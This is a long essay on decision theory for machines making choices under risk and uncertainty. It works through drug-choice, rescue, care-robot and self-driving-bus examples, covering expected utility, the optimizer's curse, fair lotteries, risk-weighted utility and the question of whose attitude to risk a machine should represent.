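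An expected-utility machine avoids the problem because it compares whole actions and never has to decide what it ought to do in each case separately. It follows a related principle, the sure-thing principle, which says that an action is best if it would be best whether or not some event happens and the choice doesn't affect the event. But this principle applies only when the same action is best in both cases, which isn't true of the two shafts.

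### What a test is worth

Suppose a free and perfectly reliable test could identify the cure. Jill could then follow a policy, meaning a plan for what to do in each situation that may arise, of running the test and prescribing whichever drug it identifies. That policy has an expected utility of 100, compared with 80 for prescribing A immediately, so the test is worth 20 points. If the test caused John pain or delay that outweighed those 20 points, Jill should skip it.

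The value of the test depends on what she would have done without it. If B has a 60% chance of being the cure, she would still prescribe A without the test, so the test is still worth 20. If the chance is 90%, she would prescribe B, which has an expected utility of 90, so the test is worth only 10.

An unreliable test may be worth nothing. If the odds are again even and the test names the right drug 75% of the time, its result raises the chance that the named drug is the cure from 50% to 75%. That is still below the break-even 80%, so Jill prescribes A whatever the result. At 90% reliability the test is worth 10 points, because the drug it names then has an expected utility of 90.

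The adviser who knows where the miners are can tell the rescuers without delay, which lets them save one more life than they could be sure of saving without help. They could also send someone down to look, but if more than one miner would drown on average while they waited, they should leave both shafts open instead.

### When the odds themselves are unknown

So far Jill has had a definite probability. Now suppose a few small trials disagree, and she can say only that the chance of B being the cure is between 40% and 95%. The expected utility of B is then between 40 and 95, that of C is between 5 and 60, and that of A is still 80.

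Jill could settle on a single best estimate. The midpoint of the range, 67.5%, favors A, but if she trusted the more optimistic trials and settled on 85%, she would prescribe B. Or she could apply maximin over the range, ranking the drugs by their lowest expected utility, as with Ann and Ben's two actions. The lowest figures are 80 for A, 40 for B and 5 for C, so she would prescribe A however much she trusted the optimistic trials. The two methods disagree whenever her best estimate is above 80%.

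People often treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Baron describes Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Y | Blue | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| V | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
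| W | Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer X to Y, and W to V. No single set of probabilities can justify both preferences. Preferring X to Y implies that red is more likely than blue, while preferring W to V implies that blue is more likely than red, since yellow wins in both V and W. Together, these preferences also violate the sure-thing principle. But maximin over the range recommends both choices, as the last column shows. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule a formal foundation in 1989 by weakening the assumptions of expected utility theory. Someone who follows it is being cautious because the odds are uncertain, which is different from being risk-averse when the odds are known.

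The rule has some appeal in medicine, where a hospital might reasonably want a policy that is acceptable no matter which of several conflicting trials is right.

Baron replies that the difference between known and unknown odds is only a matter of perception. He compares an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls with an urn of 100 red or black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to bet on the first. But the ball from the first urn comes from the top layer, and nobody knows the mixture in that layer either. And if a coin toss after the draw decides whether the player's guess or the opposite color wins, the chance of winning with the second urn is 50%, whatever the mixture. For Baron, probability is a degree of belief, and someone who refuses to bet on the outcome they consider more likely can expect to get less of what they want.

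The coin trick is also a problem for maximin in Jill's case. Suppose she has run out of drug A and John must have one of the other two. If she tosses a coin between B and C, he has a 50% chance of a cure, whatever the truth about B. That is better than the 40% at the bottom of B's range, so under maximin she should toss the coin even if her best estimate is that B has an 85% chance of curing him, which would be hard to explain to John.

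Still, a range can contain useful information even if Baron's argument is right. He gives the example of a doctor who puts the chance of a disease between 20% and 50% and promises an exact figure when the tests come back. Suppose a larger trial would show B's chance of being the cure to be either 40% or 95%, and Jill thinks these two results equally likely. Her best estimate now is 67.5%, so without the trial she prescribes A and gets 80. With the trial, she prescribes A after the bad result and B after the good one, for an average of 87.5, so the trial is worth 7.5 points. If no trial could change the 67.5%, as with the odds of a dice roll, the trial would be worth nothing. An expected-utility machine can therefore ignore the range when it has to choose immediately, but it needs the range to decide whether to find out more first.

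### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Estimates cause another problem even when they are right on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that someone who takes estimates at face value and chooses the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed. The highest estimate is often highest partly because its error happened to be favorable. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. A contractor who wins with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

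Suppose three drugs are each truly worth 80 units, and a machine's estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one unit. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is on average too high by $3/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, or about 0.85 units. With thirty such drugs, the average excess would be about 2 units.

The effect is weaker when one option really is better, though stronger than Smith and Winkler first reported. After a reader found an error in their simulation, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the average excess from 0.22 to 0.54 for options whose true values are one unit apart. At that distance, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. When the options are two units apart, the excess is 0.21 and the chooser picks the best one 92% of the time.

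*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the mistake is overvaluing the option with the highest estimate, not choosing it. That is true of the three equal drugs, but the overvaluation can cause bad decisions earlier in a plan. Suppose the errors are ten units instead of one, and the machine must decide whether to send John to a clinic that stocks all three drugs. On average, it will expect the best-looking drug there to be worth 88.5, so it may accept up to 8.5 points of cost and delay to reach a drug worth 80.

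The choice itself can go wrong when some estimates are less reliable than others. The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to mix each estimate with a prior, which is what the chooser would have expected before seeing the estimate. If the true values of such drugs vary around an average $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and an estimate $x$ has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, both normally distributed, the corrected value is

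$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-m)$$

The fraction is how much of the gap between the estimate and the prior average the chooser keeps. Suppose new skin drugs average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and Jill can choose drug A or one of two new drugs, D and E.

| Drug | Estimate | Typical error | Share kept | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| D | 90 | 20 | 0.2 | 74 |
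| E | 85 | 5 | 0.8 | 82 |

D has the highest estimate but the lowest corrected value. If the prior is accurate, choosing the drug with the highest corrected value causes no disappointment on average, because each corrected value is the average true worth of drugs with that estimate and that amount of error. With the three equal drugs, $\tau$ is 0, so the correction returns all three estimates to 80 and the excess disappears.

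The choice can depend on the prior. If new drugs averaged 60 instead of 70, E's corrected value would be 80, the same as A's. One way to get a prior is to estimate it from a group of similar options, a method called hierarchical Bayes, used in both Smith and Winkler's paper and the blog post. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent variant and reports from simulations and real evaluations at Meta Platforms that it reduced bias more than existing methods, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. Such methods work best with many comparable cases. Jill would first have to decide which earlier drugs resemble D and E, and if she counted only the ones that reached the market, her prior would also be too optimistic.

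## One dose and two patients: fairness in the distribution of chances

Suppose a machine has one dose of a drug and two patients, Ann and Ben, each of whom will live with the dose and die without it. Half a dose would save nobody. They are equally ill, would benefit equally and have waited equally long, so neither has the stronger claim. If living counts as 1 and dying as 0, giving the dose to Ann has a total utility of 1 + 0 = 1. Tossing a coin gives each patient an expected utility of 0.5, so the total is also 1. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* uses the same numbers in an example about a kidney. A machine that maximizes total expected utility ranks the two options equally, although many people think only the coin toss is fair to Ben.

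If the machine used the coin only to break ties, it would give Ann the dose every time Ben stood to gain even slightly less than she did. If Ann would gain 1 and Ben 0.999, the coin's expected utility would be 0.9995, and someone who thinks the coin is fairer would presumably give up the 0.0005 difference for it.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The usual defense of this indifference comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His theorem says that anyone who accepts three assumptions has to add up utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, put them roughly as follows:

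1. How good an option is for each person, given that person's chances, follows expected utility theory.
2. The moral ranking of options follows expected utility theory too.
3. If one option is at least as good as another for everyone, given their chances, it is at least as good morally. If it is also better for someone, it is morally better. (This is the ex ante Pareto principle.)

Mongin (1994) states the conclusion as

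$$u=\sum_i a_i u_i+b$$

where $u$ is the moral utility of an option, $u_i$ is its utility for person $i$, $a_i$ is that person's weight, and $b$ is a constant that never affects a choice. Harsanyi's original third assumption was weaker. It said only that options equally good for everyone are equally good morally, which allows zero or negative weights. The version above makes every weight positive.

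We get the sum by comparing two coin tosses. Suppose Ann and Ben could also recover partly. For Ann, a partial recovery is as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of full recovery and a 40% chance of death, so its utility for her is 0.6. For Ben, its utility is 0.8. On the moral scale, let the outcome where both die have a utility of 0 and the outcome where both recover fully have a utility of 1. We want to find the moral utility, $x$, of both recovering partly.

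1. In the linked toss, both recover partly on heads and both die on tails. In the opposed toss, Ann recovers partly and Ben dies on heads, and the reverse happens on tails. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so by ex ante Pareto the tosses are equally good.
2. The linked toss has a moral utility of 0.5$x$, because both dying counts as 0.
3. In the opposed toss, Ben dies on heads whatever happens to Ann. By ex ante Pareto, her partial recovery is then worth 0.6 of $w_A$, the moral utility of Ann recovering fully while Ben dies. Likewise, Ben's partial recovery on tails is worth 0.8 of $w_B$. The opposed toss is worth half the sum of the two.
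4. Setting the two tosses equal gives $x=0.6w_A+0.8w_B$.

That is a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities. The weights must add up to 1 because full recovery for both counts as 1. If the two matter equally, each weight is 0.5 and $x$ is 0.7. For a fixed group of people, ranking by this average gives the same order as ranking by the total.

The derivation assumes that any result for Ann can occur together with any result for Ben, although a machine with one dose can't save both. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the assumption is harmless, because a moral theory should also cover cases that are merely possible.

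The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem is about utilities, which need not measure well-being. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of 4.47, while one with 10 and one with 0 have a total of 3.16, although total well-being is the same. Ranking outcomes by this total is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it. The square root also makes each person risk-averse, because 5 units for certain is then better for them than an even chance of 10 or nothing. If the designer accepts the three assumptions and treats everyone alike, the same curve has to represent attitudes to both inequality and risk. However, no curve helps Ben, because one patient lives and one dies whether or not the machine tosses a coin, so tossing it and giving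 the dose outright still have the same expected total utility.

### Diamond's objection and Broome's reply

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the coin is better because it gives Ben what he called a "fair shake".

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss for the dose | Ann lives | Ben lives |
| Give it to Ann | Ann lives | Ann lives |

If it is equally good whichever of them lives, the two options have equally good outcomes on heads and equally good outcomes on tails. In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) use the name State Dominance for the principle that such options must be equally good. This principle follows from applying expected utility theory to the moral ranking, so Diamond's judgment conflicts with Harsanyi's second assumption. His judgment doesn't conflict with ex ante Pareto, because the coin is better for Ben and worse for Ann. *Fairness,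 Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak requirements of fair chances are inconsistent with expected utility theory's independence axiom, under which mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others never changes which is better.

John Broome replies by counting the unfairness as part of the outcome. "Ben dies after a fair toss" and "Ben dies without having had a chance" are then different outcomes, and the second is worse. If the unfairness lowers the value of the outcome by $f$, giving Ann the dose outright scores 1 − $f$ and tossing the coin still scores 1, so the machine should toss for any positive $f$. If Ben stood to gain only 0.8, tossing would score 0.9, and the machine should toss only if $f$ is above 0.1.

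A program that followed Broome would need a record of how each patient got or missed the dose, and its designer would have to choose $f$. Broome's reply also risks making the theory empty, since a designer could defend almost any choice by describing its outcomes in enough detail. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that outcomes need careful description but doubt that this alone settles which descriptions to use or whether those descriptions can avoid contradiction.

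Broome's theory of fairness, as Sharadin (2016) explains in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When a good is indivisible, a weighted lottery takes the place of satisfying them. If Ann's claim were twice as strong as Ben's, she should have two chances in three. But *Treating Broome Fairly* points out that this kind of fairness is only comparative, so the machine would also treat equal claims fairly by giving the dose to nobody. A program therefore can't maximise fairness alone. If $f$ is below 1 and there is no time to toss a coin, it will give Ann the dose instead of wasting it. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, accepts such trade-offs, arguing that a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should simply save the five. The coin would save three on average,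 so in these terms he must think the unfairness matters less than two lives.

### Rejecting a premise

Another reply is to keep ex ante Pareto and give up expected utility theory for the moral ranking. The program could calculate each patient's expected utility first, then take the square roots and add them. The outright gift then scores √1 + √0 = 1, and the coin toss scores √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41. The order of the steps matters here, although it didn't in the plain calculation, because a program that took the square roots in each outcome before averaging would get 1 for both options.

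The new ranking violates the sure-thing principle, since it prefers the coin to the gift although it would call the results equally good on heads and equally good on tails. It also causes trouble after the toss. If the coin lands heads, Ben no longer has a chance, and a program that looks only at present chances would find a second toss fairer than handing over the dose. It could go on tossing while both patients died. *Assessing risky social situations* gives Epstein and Segal's answer, which is to let decisions depend on the past, so that one toss is enough. The program would need a policy of tossing once and obeying the result, and the memory to carry it out. (Kolker and colleagues' planner excludes random policies, so it couldn't toss at all.)

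Bradley and Stefánsson also consider giving up Harsanyi's first assumption. If a half chance of the dose were worth more to a patient than half the value of getting it, the plain sum would favor the toss. But the usual alternatives to expected utility theory treat people as averse to risk. In one of Bradley and Stefánsson's examples, a chance $p$ counts as only $p^2$, so a half chance counts as a quarter and the toss scores 0.5, half as much as the gift. In general, if the patients share one attitude to risk, the toss is better only if the planner is more averse to inequality than the patients are to risk. They prefer a theory on which chances are goods whose value need not rise in proportion to the probability. A program would then need to know what chances are worth to each patient, as well as what the dose is worth. If it relied only on the patients' attitudes to risk, it would miss part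 of Ben's complaint, which doesn't seem to depend on how he feels about risk.

In *Against Fair Chances*, Eyal rejects Diamond's judgment itself. He argues that fairness doesn't apply directly to chances and that equalising them has no intrinsic value. A designer who agrees may still want the coin toss for practical reasons, because a program that breaks ties alphabetically would always choose Ann over Ben.

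### Equal chances and unequal ends

Equal chances do not determine people's outcomes. Suppose Ann and Ben each face a 50% risk of death. If their doses come from two batches, each of which may be spoiled, their risks are independent. If both doses come from one batch, the risks are fully linked, so Ann and Ben either both live or both die. If there is only one dose and the machine tosses a coin for it, the risks are opposed, so exactly one of them dies.

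| Risks | Both die | Exactly one dies | Neither dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1 |
| Fully linked | 50% | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| Opposed | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 |

Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects*, classify alternatives to minimising expected deaths by whether they evaluate prospects ex ante or ex post. An ex ante egalitarian compares people's chances and finds all three rows equally good, since Ann and Ben have the same chance in each. An ex post egalitarian compares how they end up and prefers linked risks, because Ann and Ben then share the same fate. Someone who mainly fears a catastrophe prefers opposed risks, because they rule out losing both.

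Suppose a machine counts survivors, deducts $d$ if one patient lives while the other dies, and deducts $c$ if both die. Linked risks then score 1 − 0.5$c$, opposed risks score 1 − $d$, and independent risks score halfway between them. Linked risks score higher than opposed risks if $c$ is less than 2$d$, and lower if $c$ is greater. If $c$ equals 2$d$, all three tie. Each additional survivor then adds the same amount, 1 + $d$, so the machine again ranks options by their expected number of survivors. Harsanyi's first step requires this tie, because his two tosses also differ only in whether the results are linked or opposed.

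Prioritarians who evaluate outcomes ex post also accept the tie. They value each person's fate independently of anyone else's, so it makes no difference to them which deaths coincide. Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, likewise distinguishes egalitarians from prioritarians with a pair of alternatives that prioritarians must call equally good, while egalitarians must rank one above the other.

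Ex post equality can require the machine to refuse a change that every patient wants. Suppose Ann and Ben face linked risks, with a 50% chance that both live and a 50% chance that both die. The machine can raise each patient's chance of survival to 51%, but only through a change that gives a 2% chance that both live and a 98% chance that exactly one does. Both patients would want the change. If $d$ is the penalty when only one lives, and there is no special penalty for both dying, the change scores 1.02 − 0.98$d$ against 1 for the linked risks, so the machine refuses if $d$ is more than about 0.02. Critics of ex ante Pareto reply that the principle should hold only when the outcomes are known. In 98% of cases one patient will die while the other lives, and the one who dies agreed only because nobody knew who it would be. But both patients want the extra chance because they don't know the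 outcome, and I doubt many hospitals would refuse them. Designers who want a self-driving car to share risk fairly among road users also have to choose between equal chances and equal outcomes.

### One certain death against a million small risks

Suppose the machine can either save one patient who will otherwise certainly die, or remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death from each of a million other people. The second option prevents ten expected deaths, so its expected utility is ten times as high. The two options would be equal if the group had 100,000 people.

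Contractualists object to adding up the risks this way. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an action must be justifiable to each person it affects, and each person's complaint is considered separately. The patient can complain of certain death, while each of the million can complain only of a 1 in 100,000 risk, which is small enough that people may accept it for modest conveniences. A contractualist who compares complaints ex ante would save the patient however many others faced that risk. Simply adding up harms also has awkward results, since enough mild headaches would outweigh a death.

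Giving priority to people with worse chances is not enough to reach the contractualist verdict. If the machine adds the square roots of everyone's chances of survival, saving the patient is worth 1, and removing the small risk is worth about 0.000005 per person, or 5 for a million people. The break-even group doubles to 200,000, which is still well below a million.

Critics ask why it should matter that nobody knows who will die. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of the million dies is only about 1 in 22,000. Suppose instead that the risks are linked so that exactly ten will die, and a sealed envelope contains their names. Before anyone opens it, the ex ante contractualist saves the one patient. Once it is open, ten people can complain of certain death, and a contractualist who lets numbers decide between equal complaints saves the ten. A machine that followed this reasoning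 would violate the sure-thing principle, because it could predict that its choice would reverse whatever names were inside.

If the risks are fully linked, expected deaths are still ten, but there is a 99.999% chance that nobody dies and a 0.001% chance that all million people do. The envelope would almost certainly be empty, and a contractualist who judges complaints ex post has to decide how much a million very improbable deaths should count.

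The million people can also reply in the contractualist's own terms. If all 1,000,001 had chosen a policy before anyone fell ill, each would have faced a risk of about 1 in a million of being the patient and about 1 in 100,000 of dying from the other danger. Everyone would have chosen to remove the larger risk. The contractualist can answer that the patient is now dying and never agreed to the policy. This answer has some force in a single emergency, but much less for a machine that will make such choices thousands of times, because its designer is choosing a policy in advance.

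### The robot that leaves to recharge

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, describe a similar conflict in a hospital. A care robot serves up to three patients in separate rooms. When one of them calls, the robot doesn't know whether the task is urgent, only how likely each kind of task is. In their central case, the robot is in the room of a patient who needs resuscitation. It has enough power to resuscitate the patient but not to return to its charging station afterwards, and other patients will probably need resuscitation later.

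Suppose each of the other two patients has a 70% chance of needing the robot's help, every attempt succeeds, and the robot could reach both after recharging. Staying saves one life, while leaving to recharge saves 1.4 on average. Leaving saves more lives on average whenever each later patient's chance of needing help is above 50%, so a robot that maximizes expected utility abandons the patient in front of it.

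Baum and colleagues say that at least some ethicists would condemn this. They say that even ethicists who would not condemn it should not want such a robot built, because people who saw it turn around and leave would not trust it.

If lost trust leads to deaths, for example because patients stop calling the robot, the calculation can include them. The robot stays if the loss of trust would cause more than 0.4 deaths in expectation. If it were certain that there would be ten later patients, the robot would stay only if the loss of trust would cause more than nine. Baum and colleagues concede that a full consequentialist moral agent would take effects on trust into account, but they deny that such a robot is one. That is a fair reason to have the designer make the estimate instead of the robot, but it doesn't show that maximising expected utility is the wrong standard.

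The prediction about trust is also uncertain, and Baum and colleagues support it only by asking readers to imagine the scene. People might equally distrust a robot they found with a flat battery beside two dead patients. If each of the three patients were equally likely to be the first to need help, each would face a 47% risk of death if the robot stays and a 33% risk if it leaves, so well-informed patients might prefer a robot that leaves. And if trust were the only reason to stay, the robot could leave whenever nobody was watching. The contractualist has a better argument for staying, because the present patient, who would certainly die if the robot left, has a stronger complaint than either of the others, who would each face a 70% risk if it stayed.

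Baum and colleagues propose a "deontic filter", which removes forbidden actions before the robot maximises expected utility among the rest. In their example, the robot must answer a high-priority request, but must recharge if the request is low-priority and answering it would leave too little power to get back. The filter protects the patient in the room without estimating trust, but it works only if the request's priority is known. For uncertain cases, they suggest weighing each principle by its importance and by the probability that it applies. If answering high-priority requests has a weight of 10 and recharging a weight of 1, a robot low on power should answer whenever the chance that the request is high-priority is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The designer must again decide how much one principle counts against the other. Baum and colleagues mention infinite weights as a way to rule out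 such trade-offs, but with that lexical priority the robot would answer almost every call until its battery ran out.

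## Saving one person for certain or perhaps three

Leaving to recharge would let the care robot save more patients on average, but it would also mean abandoning someone who needed it. In her seminar talk *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma describes a case that raises only the question of risk. A self-driving bus is heading for ten people and can't avoid a fatal collision. It can swerve left and save one of them for certain, or swerve right, with a 50% chance of saving three and a 50% chance of saving nobody.

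Swerving right saves 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral bus swerves right. Thoma thinks a person might prefer to be sure of saving someone, and that this isn't obviously irrational or wrong. For anyone who disagrees, she lowers the chance of saving three to 34%. Swerving right still saves more people on average (1.02) than saving one for certain, because the break-even probability is one in three.

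*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma 2022) applies the same numbers to a rescue center with one team and two accidents. Thoma finds it very hard to see what would be wrong with saving one person for certain when the chance of saving three is 34%. That seems right, but the intuition may come from doubt about the estimate. At 33% the calculation favors saving the one, and few people would trust an estimate to the nearest percentage point when lives depended on it.

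Such emergencies are rare, so Thoma's talk also includes a more ordinary case. A self-driving car in the left lane is approaching a person standing beside a broken-down car, while another car with two people in it is coming up behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that the person stumbles into the road and dies. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the car behind. Staying causes 0.003 expected deaths and changing lanes 0.002, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. A cautious driver might stay to rule out killing two people.

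Thoma assumes that every life counts equally and that nothing else differs between the options. She also assumes that the machine can't choose at random, which sets aside the fairness of giving everyone a chance.

### Two meanings of utility

Expected utility theory allows some caution, as with the square root of well-being. If the utility of money is its square root, £100 for certain has an expected utility of 10, while a 50% chance of £300 has an expected utility of 8.66. This caution makes good sense for money, because most people have less use for the third hundred pounds than for the first.

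It makes less sense for lives, since the third person saved matters as much as the first. Whether the theory still permits swerving left depends on what utility means. On the substantive interpretation, utility measures how far an outcome meets the goal, or how good it is. If the goal is to save lives and all lives count equally, saving three has three times the utility of saving one, and the bus has to swerve right. This interpretation rules out what Thoma calls "pure" risk aversion, meaning caution about the goal itself.

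On the formal interpretation, utility is only a set of numbers that represents someone's preferences, if those preferences are consistent. A person who swerves left at 50% has a utility for three lives that is less than twice their utility for one. A person who stays in the lane must count two deaths as more than three times as bad as one. These numbers describe how the person gambles and don't imply that the third life is worth less.

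According to Thoma, designers of artificial agents usually adopt the substantive interpretation. They write the machine's goals into an objective function, then program or train the machine to maximise the function's expected value. This commits the designers to risk neutrality, and she thinks they seldom notice.

A designer could make the bus swerve left by setting its utility to the square root of the number of lives saved. Swerving left then scores 1, and swerving right averages 0.87. But suppose the bus saved someone earlier in the day and still includes that person in its count. Swerving left now brings the total to two, which scores 1.41, while swerving right brings it to four or leaves it at one, which averages 1.5. The bus would swerve right, although nothing about the emergency had changed.

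### Weighting the probabilities

The philosopher Lara Buchak leaves the utilities alone and changes the weight of the probabilities. Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the utility of the worst outcome. It then adds each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. If the utilities of the outcomes, from worst to best, are $u_1,\dots,u_n$, an action scores

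$$u_1+\sum_{k=2}^{n} r\big(P(u\ge u_k)\big)\,(u_k-u_{k-1})$$

where $r$ is a function that turns probabilities into weights. If $r(p)=p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r(p)=p^2$, as in Bradley and Stefánsson's example, swerving right scores 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and swerving left scores 1, so left wins. Right would need a chance of about 58% to draw level. Squaring has a simple meaning here. It scores an action by the average of the worse of two independent tries, and only one time in four do two tries at swerving right both succeed.

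However, the squared weights don't keep the car in its lane. Staying scores −0.006 and changing lanes scores −0.004, because squaring roughly doubles the weight of both small dangers and leaves their ratio almost the same. A rule that weights the chance of a bad outcome by its square root keeps the car in its lane, with scores of −0.055 for staying and −0.063 for changing. This rule also sends the bus left. So a designer can't infer what someone would want on the road from their choice in the bus case.

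The usual evidence for such rules is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes them. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utilities fit both preferences if outcomes are weighted by their probabilities. If nothing is worth 0, $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth $v$, the first preference requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.1$v$, so 0.1$v$ must be less than 0.11, but the second requires 0.1$v$ to be more than 0.11. Squared weights fit both preferences if $v$ is 2. The certain $1 million is then worth 1 and the gamble 0.99, while the chance of $5 million is worth 0.02 and the chance of $1 million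 0.012.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also cite experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse and only 13% to 29% were risk-neutral. But the participants were gambling for their own money, so the figures are weak evidence about how anyone should gamble with other people's lives. Buchak argues that two people can want the same things equally and still differ over how to pursue them, because the more cautious one thinks that securing something moderate serves her aims better than making something excellent possible.

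One objection is that her rule can make a machine abandon its plans. In Allais's first choice, both options pay $1 million in the 89% case. Suppose the machine first finds out whether that case has occurred. If it hasn't, the machine must choose between a certain $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. With the same numbers as before, these score 1 and 1.65, so it takes the gamble, although it had ranked the plan of taking the certain million higher and intended to follow it. The machine could commit to its plan in advance or decline to find out, but a machine that maximises expected utility never needs to do either.

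A second objection seems to me more serious for a machine that makes choices for other people. Like the penalty for unequal outcomes, squared weights can make it reject a change that everyone affected wants. Suppose exactly one of two people will survive, each with a 50% chance, and the machine can raise both chances to 70% by arranging that they either both live or both die. If it squares the probability of each possible number of survivors, the change scores 0.7² × 2 = 0.98 and leaving things as they are scores 1. The machine therefore rejects the change, although neither person benefits from the certainty that exactly one of them will survive.

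The rule's result also depends on how many people the machine counts. Applied to the bus alone, the rule favors swerving left. If the machine instead applies it to everyone who survives on the roads that day, a number that might vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 20, swerving right raises the score by about 1.47 and swerving left raises it by 1, so the bus should swerve right. A designer would have to justify applying the rule to the bus alone.

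### Whose choice it is

In her chapter, Thoma asks on whose behalf the machine is choosing, a question she calls the moral proxy problem. The machine might act for what she calls a low-level agent, such as a car's owner or the local authority that runs a rescue center, who would otherwise have faced this one choice. It might instead act for a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator, whose decision settles thousands of choices at once. If an owner may reasonably be cautious, a machine that acts for her should be able to be cautious too, perhaps through a setting she controls, but a designer has to consider the total across all the choices.

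Suppose a designer must settle a hundred independent cases like the bus's with a single instruction. Always swerving left saves exactly 100 people.

| Chance of saving three | Average saved by always going right | Chance that right saves fewer than 100 | Score for right with squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | about 0.04% | about 141 |
| 34% | 102 | about 46% | about 94 |

At 50%, swerving right is almost certain to save more people. Even a designer who uses the squared weights should choose it, switching from left to right once there are three cases to decide together. Thoma concludes that caution in each case would be unreasonable from the designer's position. The result is similar in the lane case, where over 100,000 repetitions, staying in the lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes kills about 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more is roughly 1 in 10,000.

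At 34%, repetition strengthens the case for swerving right much less. Always swerving right saves fewer people than always swerving left nearly half the time, and a designer with squared weights should still choose left. Right would score higher for that designer only after about 1,600 cases, and the chance of saving fewer people would fall to 1% only after about 27,000. One manufacturer might never see that many unavoidable bus crashes. Thoma's argument from repetition is therefore strong only when the choice is common and the options differ clearly in expected value.

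She gives arguments for both answers to the proxy problem. The car could be treated as the owner's proxy because the owner decides to use it, may witness the accident and has to live with the memory. Reasonable people also disagree about risk, which is a reason for companies and governments not to impose one attitude on everyone. And it seems unfair to hold an owner responsible for a choice that makes sense only across a whole fleet. The car could instead be treated as the designer's proxy because the designer makes the compound choice and would have to ignore foreseeable deaths to build cautious cars. Luck also partly determines which owner's car meets such an emergency, so it may be fairer to place responsibility higher up.

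Thoma doesn't choose between cautious and risk-neutral fleets. Cautious fleets would almost certainly kill more people, while risk-neutral fleets would take decisions away from individuals and sometimes save nobody when they could have saved someone. She argues that designers and owners can't avoid the problem by sharing responsibility, because they must first agree whether they are deciding one case or thousands.

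Clatterbuck and colleagues draw a related distinction between proxies and tools. A proxy, such as an assistant that arranges someone's meetings, represents that person and should copy her attitude to risk. A tool only has to produce good results, so its developer can set its attitude to risk or let users choose from several, as pension providers do with cautious and aggressive funds. The bus fits neither description well, because most of the people it may kill are not its users.

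Buchak recommends that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, we assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. In her example, a carpool driver with broken seatbelts would need every passenger's permission to drive anyway, but not to stop for repairs and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt this asymmetry because it accounts for the harm of exposing people to a loss but not the harm of depriving them of a gain. Their doubt is hard to dismiss in the bus case, where the gain is two more lives saved.

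The four people in danger can also argue for swerving right without appealing to repetition, by asking, like the million people at small risk, which policy everyone would have chosen in advance. If they didn't know where they would be standing, swerving left would give each of them a 25% chance of survival. Swerving right would give each 37.5%, or 25.5% if the chance of saving the three were only 34%. The person on the left can reply, as the dying patient could, that she never agreed to such a policy. Her complaint is about fairness, though, and doesn't justify caution about the number of people saved.

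### When the cases fail together

Thoma stipulates that the hundred cases are independent, but they may not be in a fleet that runs the same software. In the extreme case, one undetected fault determines whether all the right swerves work or none do. Always going right then saves 300 people or nobody, with equal probability. The chance of doing worse than always going left is 50%, however many buses there are, and the squared rule favors left by 100 to 75.

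A small risk shared by all the cases also limits how much repetition can help. If there is a 1% chance that a fault makes every right swerve fail, then even over a million cases there is at least a 1% chance that swerving right saves fewer people than swerving left.

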